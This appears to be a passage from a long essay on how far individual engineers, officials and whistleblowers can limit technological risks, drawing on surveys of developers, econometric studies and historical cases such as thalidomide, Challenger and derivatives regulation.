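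A machine-learning researcher who worried that governments would misuse software that identifies people from their faces succeeded with an argument that was only partly about ethics. He told his managers that the team was too small to build the software, and steered them towards the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Others resisted quietly, rather like Lipsky's housing clerks. One engineer deliberately did a poor job on a system for getting past spam filters. Another openly refused to rush out a hospital software update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

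Leaving had mixed results. One person turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and decided it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly. A consultant assigned to a model for finding customers likely to take on unsustainable debts thought his departure had probably ended the project, because nobody else there could have put the software into use. An engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations and proposed switching off the tracking whenever they left the site. His manager agreed the company shouldn't monitor their movements but said the change was too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project he had worked on.

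People who have left a project are not well placed to know why it ended, so these accounts are weak evidence that a resignation stopped anything. They are still consistent with the game between the engineer and her company, in which threatening to leave works only if the company needs her.

Leaving was also easier for some engineers than for others. Savings, a life insurance payment and parents who promised to help made it easier to act, while dependants and medical conditions made it harder. Engineers on employer-sponsored visas in the United States might have to leave the country unless they found another job quickly. One interviewee's director could not fire him during his contract but told him his career in the aid sector was more or less over.

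Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Easy access to executives helped some people raise concerns, but others found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One engineer spoke up more readily when he worked remotely because he cared less what his manager thought. The engineer in the crane and insurance cases was once so upset by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave more easily if asked to do something unethical. A bad experience may make a person quicker to leave and less willing to object the next time.

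Widder and colleagues conclude that training and checklists focus too much on helping engineers notice ethical problems. The engineers in the study had noticed the problems but lacked the power to fix them. But because the researchers looked for people with concerns, the study cannot show how common the concerns or the failures are.

### A more favourable survey

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed a broader group. They recruited 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in August 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 123 reported ethical issues in their employer's software. Only people who reported such issues answered the last four questions in this table:

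| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Did your employer ask you to contribute to software you considered unethical? | At least once | 68 of 181 (38%) |
| Do you feel that your employer valued your opinions on ethical issues? | Yes | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| Could you intervene when you noticed ethical issues? | Rarely or never | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did you give your views to more senior colleagues? | Rarely or never | 23 of 122 (19%) |
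| Did those views influence the final product? | Rarely or never | 31 of 116 (27%) |

Most of these people felt that their employer listened, and only a quarter said that they could rarely or never intervene. These findings are much more positive than those from 2023. One likely reason is that the survey used a broad list of ethical issues, including accessibility and transparency. A button that blind users cannot find is more like the crane error than payday lending, since fixing it does not threaten anyone's business. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they were "able to intervene", which might mean anything from filing a complaint to stopping a launch.

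The survey also seems to contradict the 2023 interviews about who has the most difficulty raising concerns. Women were more likely than men to feel that employers valued their opinions, and Black respondents were more likely to feel this than White ones. But 62 of the 217 respondents were White men from richer countries (the "Global North") and 61 were Black women from poorer ones (the "Global South"), so the effects of race, sex and country are almost impossible to separate. About a third of respondents lived in Africa. The results are weak evidence of whether a Black woman at a company in California takes a greater risk by speaking up than a White male colleague.

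The studies agree that deadlines can interfere with ethical considerations. Most respondents said their teams prioritized high quality standards when developing new features. Of the 22 whose teams put market deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose teams put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but the pattern fits what ethics staff said about launches. It may also explain why Kate's appeal to product quality might work in some teams and fail in others.

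### Would developers refuse?

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports the most widely publicised figure on compliance. The paper, by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, appeared online in a journal in January 2026. In mid-2024 the research firm RIWI surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area by smartphone and collected 421 complete responses.

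More than half of respondents said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project they worked on at their current company. Respondents also said what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, such as "being asked to create a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens". In that case, 74% said they would still implement it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

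The second question is hypothetical, but Miklian and Hoelscher write that most developers "still comply with problematic directives", a claim that would require data on what developers had done. The example is also ambiguous, because ordinary security cameras could be used to surveil citizens, and a developer might see nothing wrong with building such a feature. The trade publication IT Brew removed this ambiguity when it reported the result, describing a feature "that surveils citizens".

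The 74% may also include people who would object first and comply afterwards. Over half of the social media employees chose the answer "I would do it without significant objection", so another answer presumably covered implementing the feature under protest. The published paper omits the full questionnaire, which the researchers offer on request. On the other hand, people tend to give answers that make them look good, and more of them might comply under real pressure than said so in the survey.

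In the same survey, 81% of respondents said the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". If they are right, one person can have a large effect on a product, but that person is the chief executive or founder.

### Students choosing an employer

Technologists choose where to apply before they have a job to risk. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. When respondents ranked six listed considerations, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

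The survey then compared each person's applications with their stated concerns. Someone who worried about military work and had applied to a company with military contracts, for instance, saw examples of those contracts. Only 55% of people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who would not change their minds said salary and prestige mattered more. Others argued that every large company does something objectionable, or that the company would hire someone else.

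This last argument is a small-scale version of the structural view, and its strength depends on the job market. One of the engineers in the 2022 study remembered that every developer he knew had found work even after the 2008 financial crash, and concluded that developers had a duty to be stubborn about ethics because "this work doesn't get done without us". The Canadian students described a market so bad that one of them would take an internship from Satan to avoid homelessness. When many qualified people want the same job, an applicant who turns it down gives up more and has less effect on the company.

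Other students placed the responsibility with managers, lawmakers or users. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, blames the industry for this attitude. It argues that companies treat developers as marginal in matters of moral responsibility, even though they are central to the business of AI.

The students also thought they cared more than their peers did. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field was strongly concerned. These figures are only loosely comparable, because a field may not be strongly concerned overall even if a fifth of its members are. Still, people who wrongly believe they are alone are less likely to speak up. In the 2022 study, one engineer felt like an outcast at work, while another used the staff directory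 to find like-minded colleagues and start discussion groups.

### Whose values?

Giving technologists more power would not necessarily bring products closer to what the public wants. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) uses earlier studies and new data to show that AI developers' values and ideological orientations differ significantly from those of the broader public. *Why AI is so alert to racism*, from the Institute for Future Studies, reports that an earlier study by the same researchers found bosses at technology companies to be considerably more conservative than their employees.

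Developers do not all think alike. BFHU's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* reports that Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem analysed nearly ten years of European Social Survey data and found that developers were more liberal and individualist than the public and other professionals, but also varied a good deal among themselves. Some of the students in the job-search survey would have been honoured to do military work, and one called spying on others a patriotic duty. An engineer with these views might defend a surveillance product through the same routes that a colleague uses to try to stop it.

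Selling and Strimling call the research on AI developers "limited and often contradictory". The contradictions are clearest on how much power developers have. Selling believes technology employees influence product design much more than employees in other industries do. In Brookings' *Researchers united*, a venture capitalist argues that the people who build AI may have more power over its effects than chief executives do. But the Bay Area developers thought their chief executives' beliefs had a strong influence, and most of the ethics staff and engineers interviewed in 2023 described how little they could change.

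Some of this disagreement probably comes from describing different people. The venture capitalist was writing about researchers at the leading AI companies, whose skills are scarce, whereas many of Widder's interviewees were contractors whom a client could replace. Influence over how a product works is also different from the power to stop it. An engineer may make dozens of design choices a week that no manager reviews and still be unable to delay a launch.

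### People who could not talk

Confidentiality agreements limit all of this research. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed such agreements or because company lawyers had advised them not to talk, and four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. Olson and colleagues expected the same problem and made most of their questions optional. People who know about the most serious disputes may well be under the strictest agreements, in which case the studies miss the cases that matter most for governance. It is hard to say whether those cases would show more failures or more successes, since a company has reason to hide both a dangerous product it launched and one that an engineer stopped before launch.

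Relying on volunteers also distorts the results, though not always in the same direction. People who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so computer science students in general may care even less about ethics when job hunting than the 129 respondents did. The study of engineers left out people who had never had a concern and people who had one but preferred not to discuss it.

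The researchers also removed the names of companies and products, so outsiders can't check whether the hospital update went ahead later or whether another contractor finished the location-tracking app. The studies leave out the other side of each dispute. The manager who threatened to fire the engineer over the insurance software might have remembered a contract that kept the firm in business, or a technical objection that seemed minor at the time.

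## Measured effects of individuals in large-sample studies and experiments

Interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell, but economists and psychologists have found other ways to look for the influence of individuals. Some check whether results change when one person replaces another in a post. Others run experiments that randomly assign people to receive a message or to see a colleague refuse an order. Most of this research concerns economic growth, public purchasing, benefit claims, fraud and taxes, where there is plenty of data, and very little of it deals with new technology.

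### When a leader dies

Leaders often change because conditions in the country have changed. Voters tend to re-elect governments during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high, so a change in growth after a change of leader may have nothing to do with the leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, which may be a response to conditions in the country. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 such deaths with usable growth figures.

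For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth varies anyway, so they tested whether these changes were larger than usual. If leaders make no difference, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5, where σ² is the country's ordinary year-to-year variance in growth. They divided each squared change by this number and averaged the results over all the deaths. The average, J, should be about 1 if leaders don't matter and larger if they do.

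J came out at 1.312. The effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five leaders in six) is then:

effect = √((J − 1) × σ² / 5)

With σ at about 6 percentage points, this gives roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect. The formula assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, growth changes less when one replaces the other, and the formula underestimates the true effect.

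The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than its size might suggest. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would still turn up about 6% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's two tests and about 2% on the other. The effect was 2.1 percentage points in autocracies (29 deaths), but in democracies (22 deaths) the test statistic J was exactly 1, the value expected if leaders had no effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in the nine regimes without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it in the 15 that had them.

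Growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence, because it depends on what millions of people do, and a leader may change many policies without affecting it. This result therefore seems to be only limited evidence against the influence of people who govern new technology in democracies, most of whom work under parties, legislatures and courts. The closest parallel in technology to a leader without those constraints may be a founder whom no board can overrule. Leaders' deaths can also be used to estimate only the effect of replacing a leader, not what would have happened if the same leader had kept quiet.

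*Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that the 1.5-point figure shows that leaders matter in general, but not how much any one leader contributed. For example, growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death, but some of that increase might have happened without a change of leader.

### Officials who move between offices

Lower down, officials change posts so often that researchers can compare them without waiting for anyone to die. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied the officers who buy goods for Russian schools, hospitals and ministries. An invented example shows how their method works. Suppose Olga buys paper for a school and a hospital, and Ivan buys it for the same hospital and a museum. If the hospital pays 10% less when Olga does the buying, the hospital itself can't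 be the reason. Comparing Olga's prices at the school and the hospital then shows how much the organisation matters. With thousands of overlaps like this, a statistical model can estimate a separate effect for each officer and each organisation:

log price = item + officer + organisation + chance

Best and colleagues studied 16 million purchases made between 2011 and 2016, and used the contract text to sort them into narrow categories so that they could compare similar purchases. The average officer in the data worked with 5.2 organisations. Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, and officers alone for about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers (officer and organisation together) had done as well as a buyer at the 75th percentile, the state would have saved about 12% of its spending on such purchases, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid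 less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns.

All these officers worked under the same federal rules. The better ones set lower maximum prices and attracted and admitted more bidders. Lipsky described the same kind of discretion among welfare clerks but could not measure its effect in money, as is possible here.

The effect of a rule can also depend on who applies it. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic goods by paying winners who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. The least effective quarter of buyers saved 12% under this policy, while the most effective quarter saved only 0.7%. Best and colleagues explain that ineffective buyers attract few bidders, so the policy drew in Russian firms that would otherwise have stayed away, whereas effective buyers already had enough competition. This finding probably carries over to technology better than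 the 39% figure does. A detailed checklist might improve the work of a weak inspectorate but slow down a strong one, so whoever drafts a safety rule needs to know who will apply it.

Officers choose where to work, which weakens the method. If they moved mainly to organisations that suited them unusually well or were already improving, the model would overestimate their effect. Best and colleagues tested for this and found that prices fell sharply when a better officer took over, as would be expected if the officer caused the change.

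In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) used a similar method to study the offices that process claims for Italy's social security agency. An anti-corruption law forces managers of the main offices to move every five years, which makes their moves less a matter of choice. The agency counts the claims each office processes and weights them by how long they should take, from six minutes for an overdue pension payment to four hours for a mortgage. Fenizia found that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's output per worker by 10%.

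The working paper, Fenizia (2020), covers 851 managers and 494 offices between 2011 and 2017. Managers explained 9% of the variation in productivity, and the lasting features of the offices explained about three times as much. Productivity rose under good managers because their offices kept up output with fewer staff. The managers could hardly hire or fire anyone, but older employees tended to retire when a good manager arrived, reportedly because the new manager gave the more prestigious tasks to other people. The quality of the offices' work did not fall.

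Studies of hospital managers conflict. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Propper, Janke and Sadun, 2019) found, according to Fenizia, that chief executives of large public hospitals in England did not affect their hospitals' performance. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that a Chilean government reform, which introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for public hospital chief executives, reduced hospital deaths by 8%. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. English hospitals may have kept replacing one chief executive with a similar one, which could explain the different results.

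Pay can also affect who holds a post. Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* that after Italy capped top public salaries in 2014, the managers affected became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. They estimate that the cap lowered the productivity of public management by about 2% and saved only 0.1% of employment costs. This problem may be worse for a ministry that competes with technology companies for the same few experts.

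### Who exposes corporate fraud

Procurement officers and office managers affect results through how well they do their ordinary jobs, but whistleblowing goes beyond the job. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) measured how often it brings wrongdoing to light. They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed the alleged fraud first.

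Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets (7%). The media and regulators of particular industries each accounted for 13%. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever exposed a fraud first, so they attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the case may count as the journalist's, so 17% could be too low.

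Money seems to strongly influence whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, people who report such fraud can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The comparison was not randomized, but the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences. The successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million.

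Employees also risked a lot by speaking up. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Where the employee's name was public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. A 2002 law offered whistleblowers protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. In the game between the engineer and her company, such a law was supposed to lower c, what she loses by objecting, but it apparently didn't lower it enough. A reward instead raises what she gains by objecting.

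It is less clear how much difference these employees made. The study records who first revealed each fraud. Without the employee who revealed it, a journalist might have found the same fraud a month later, or nobody might have found it for ten years. The study also excludes frauds that remain secret.

The employees succeeded partly because they come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. This should apply equally to technology, since an engineer who runs safety tests will know about a failed one before any regulator does. The rewards are harder to copy because they are a share of recovered money, and a company that releases a dangerous product may owe nothing if no one has been harmed yet. It may not even have broken a law, in which case there is no obvious agency to tell.

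### An email about AI

Policy entrepreneurs have to get politicians' attention before they can persuade them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested ways to do this for AI policy. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. The emails contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the organisation. The emails also presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

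Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices would have responded to the control email, about 128 would respond to the expert information and 134 to the story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work just as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. This is mildly encouraging for officials and advocates who worry they must always talk about competition.

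However, the experiment measured clicks rather than votes, and a story that attracts attention can still fail to persuade. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. The click experiment also compared kinds of message rather than kinds of people, so we can't tell from it whether a well-connected advocate would have done better than an unknown one.

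The researchers write on the website The Living Library that they ran the experiment in late 2021, when few legislators had dealt with AI. Offices in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources. In their 2024 LSE blog post about the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, the researchers call this a dilemma because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

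AI is no longer a new subject for these politicians. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, but later events put this in doubt, so Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in three states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. An email may be less likely to persuade a legislator whose party has already taken a position. The results therefore apply best to the next technology that legislators haven't heard much about.

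### Mayors and reminder letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) followed politicians through to a policy decision. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy, and thousands of their municipalities belong to a national confederation that agreed to help with the research. The experiment covered 1,818 municipalities. The researchers randomly selected 881 of them and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session at the confederation's 2016 convention in Brasília. A presenter described letters that remind people to pay their taxes and summarised randomised trials showing that the letters work.

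Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were using such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so if the session changed nothing for the others, an invitation raised the probability by about 4 points, or some 33 extra municipalities across the whole invited group. Judged by counterfactual effect, whoever arranged the session may have achieved more than many people do in years of lobbying.

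In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered to sell 764 officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies of programmes for young children. The officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and they gave up more for studies with larger samples. On average they moved their estimates towards the findings, but about a quarter did not change their minds.

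Lack of information may be the main reason politicians don't use reminder letters, but the letters are cheap and simple, and they bring in money. Hjort and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether information would have the same effect on more expensive and difficult policies. They also can't rule out that mayors adopted the letters simply because they had heard of them, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

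Safety rules for a new technology usually differ from reminder letters because they cost somebody money, companies may oppose them, and there are seldom any trials to present as evidence. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what Nathan and Hyams called accidental neglect than to how such rules fare.

### Refusing an unethical request

Mayors who used the letters risked very little. Disobeying someone in authority is riskier, and two laboratory experiments suggest that people greatly overestimate their readiness to do it. In the earlier experiment, at a university in Amsterdam, a stern researcher told each of 149 students about a sensory deprivation study he had run. He said that people in complete isolation had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had kept going when two of them asked to stop. He wanted to repeat the study with students, so he asked each participant to write an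 enthusiastic message urging friends they had named earlier to take part, without mentioning the dangers.

He then left the room. The participants could write the message or refuse, and they could also report him by putting a form in a mailbox for the university's research committee. The sensory deprivation study did not exist. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do:

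| | Obey | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Nearly two-thirds thought they would report the researcher, but fewer than one in ten participants did. Of the 14 who reported him, nine had also written the message he wanted, and only five had openly refused. Personality tests did not distinguish the people who obeyed from the others, but so few people refused or reported him that the tests could have missed small or moderate differences.

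Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, repeated a modified version of the experiment with 600 students in Palermo, without the mailbox. As before, most students who only imagined the situation (86%) said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced the researcher alone did. The description may have exaggerated the gap, since asking students "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong.

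Small changes to the situation could greatly change how many participants refused. When two other students secretly working with the researchers objected and refused in the same room, 76% of participants refused too. When the researcher mentioned that the previous student had refused, only 26% did, which is not reliably different from 21%. Also asking participants to attend a series of long meetings raised refusals to 59%. Some people evidently refused for reasons other than ethics. One admitted that the research seemed valuable but the meetings did not appeal.

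These results are a further reason to distrust surveys, such as the one in the Bay Area, that ask developers how they would respond to a troubling order. The students, however, had only a few minutes to decide, alone and in front of a stranger. An engineer may have weeks to think and can talk to colleagues, but she also has a salary to lose, while the students in Palermo had received €4. These differences have opposing effects, so the students' percentages can't be applied directly to engineers.

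The effect of having company in objecting suggests that the first person to object in a meeting can probably matter a great deal, even if she would have achieved nothing alone. Hearing that someone refused elsewhere may have much less effect, although a passing remark about one unknown student is a weak test of that.

### Outcomes that are rare, late and hard to measure

Procurement officers in Russia made millions of purchases, but a laboratory may go for decades without a serious accident. Suppose that a certain kind of accident happens in 1% of years under an ordinary safety officer and in 0.5% of years under an excellent one. Halving the risk of a disaster is a huge achievement. The number of years that a researcher would have to observe in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

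n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is about 4,700, so the researcher would need about 9,400 years of records from similar laboratories. By comparison, detecting a rise from 32% to 42% in the use of reminder letters takes about 360 municipalities in each group, if every mayor in one group attends the session. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal an effect. This approach can't work for a global catastrophe, which has no past cases to count.

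Fenizia's method attributes each quarter's output to the manager in charge at the time. This is reasonable for benefit claims, but it would also assign delayed effects to the wrong person. If a manager neglected safety and an accident happened six years later, under her successor, the method would count the accident against her successor and the accident-free years in her favor. A manager who spent her time on precautions would look unproductive until long after she had left.

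Even with enough time and enough cases, researchers would have to agree on what to measure. Performance was easier to measure for the Russian buyers, whose single main goal was a low price, and for the Italian agency, which had a standard time for every type of claim. An inspector who finds many faults may be unusually thorough or may have worse laboratories to inspect. People disagree about whether delaying a product is good or bad. Some of the most important posts, such as head of a national regulator, have only one holder at a time, so there is nobody in the same job to compare that person with.

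Researchers can learn more by studying decisions instead of disasters. Hjort and colleagues did this by counting the municipalities that used the letters, which they could assume were useful because earlier trials had tested them. An agency that assigned applications to reviewers at random could compare how often each reviewer demanded more safety tests. It could then tell how much an application's outcome depended on who reviewed it, but not which reviewers were right.

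## Historical cases of officials, scientists and engineers who tried to limit a risk

Disasters may be too rare to study statistically, but historians and official inquiries can sometimes trace a single decision through letters, minutes and testimony. Five well-documented cases concern a sleeping pill, a rocket launch, a financial market, nuclear physics and germ weapons. The people who tried to limit these risks ranged from a drug reviewer who could refuse an application to a refugee physicist without a job.

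### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative developed by the German company Grünenthal. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Warsh (2018) writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work six weeks earlier. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, her wartime research on malaria drugs had made her aware of how differently drugs can affect a fetus.

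A 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug. If the FDA missed the deadline, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey said in an oral history for the FDA that she had heard of this happening once by oversight. But the company had to supply the evidence of safety, and a reviewer who found it incomplete could send the application back. Kelsey could therefore block Merrell's drug, though she had to justify each refusal in writing and meet a new deadline whenever the company resubmitted its application.

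Kelsey's two fellow reviewers also found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might tolerate large doses only because they absorbed little of it. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter too, but did not mention it until she asked. He then went to Europe to investigate and came back suggesting that poor diet might be partly to blame. Kelsey was not convinced. Other doctors at the FDA were already worried about what drugs did to newborn babies, and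 she reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. She objected because nobody had shown the drug to be safe, though she did not foresee that it would cause missing limbs.

Merrell could point out that Europeans had used thalidomide for years, and that people were more likely to survive an overdose of it than one of barbiturates, the common sleeping pills of the time. Kelsey saw some truth in this. The company also wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Murray kept phoning, and in September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a conference to put its case. The investigators stopped criticising the FDA when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

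On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of affected babies at more than 2,500 in Germany and 17 in the United States. Kelsey's veto had not covered the thalidomide that Merrell sent to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and the FDA learned how many doctors had received it only after the company withdrew its application. About half of the American cases came from these supplies and the rest from pills obtained abroad. Congress had been arguing over stricter drug laws for five or six years, and it passed them almost immediately after newspapers reported the story.

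Another reviewer would probably have sent the first application back too, since the chemist and the pharmacologist also found it incomplete. Kelsey could keep refusing later versions without proving that the drug was dangerous, but a less persistent reviewer might have accepted Merrell's offer to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and approved the drug in the spring or summer of 1961. Thalidomide would then have been on sale for months, in a country with more than three times West Germany's population, before the evidence of its dangers arrived from Europe. Most of Kelsey's counterfactual effect probably comes from preventing those months of sales.

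### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, he found soot where hot gas had blown past the first ring in a joint, and he suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal in time. That July he warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that failing to fix the joint could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a team to work on the problem, but Boisjoly complained that it lacked support. He later had one evening to make his case to people who wanted proof of danger.

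On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and recommended against launching the shuttle Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the booster joints on a cold flight a year earlier. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had no vote, but his employer nearly had a veto, because a senior NASA manager said that although the recommendation appalled him, he would not launch against it.

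NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was trying to invent a new launch rule the night before a launch. He also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold seemed doubtful. He expected the second ring in each joint to hold if the first did not. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted without the engineers, and Thiokol changed its recommendation. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

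Lund told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident (1986), that engineers normally had to show that a rocket was ready to fly. That night they had to show that it wasn't, and they couldn't. The commission found that the discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included:

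| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 24. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest is the number of ways to pick four flights from seven divided by the number of ways to pick four from 24, which is 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. This is a much stronger argument than the one the engineers made, though it isn't proof, partly because the commission drew the dividing line afterwards.

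In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and the engineers had together come to accept a little more O-ring damage after each successful flight, and that the managers followed their normal rules on the night of the teleconference. She rejected the common view that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. On her account, replacing Mulloy with another manager from the same organisation might have changed nothing.

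Boisjoly ultimately had no effect on the launch, although his company supported him and his colleagues for part of the evening. He had more influence afterwards. The memos he gave the commission helped it establish that Thiokol had known about the problem, and NASA redesigned the joint before the shuttle flew again 32 months later. Colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

### Brooksley Born and over-the-counter derivatives

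Unlike Boisjoly, Brooksley Born ran an organisation. From 1996 to 1999 she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small US agency that regulates futures markets. She was worried about over-the-counter derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and banks and their clients negotiate them privately instead of trading them on an exchange. No regulator had full information about who owed what to whom. Several companies had already lost large sums on such contracts, and investments of this kind had helped bankrupt Orange County, California, in 1994.

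In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a document asking whether the market in over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules, for instance on disclosure and record-keeping. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected publicly the same day. They doubted that Born's agency had the authority to regulate these contracts, and feared that merely asking the question could do damage. American law generally banned futures trading outside exchanges, so if the agency implied that the contracts were futures, anyone losing money on one might ask a court to cancel it. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, told Congress that Born had cast a shadow of uncertainty over a thriving market. Greenspan thought professional traders could look after themselves,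 and other opponents warned that the business would move to London.

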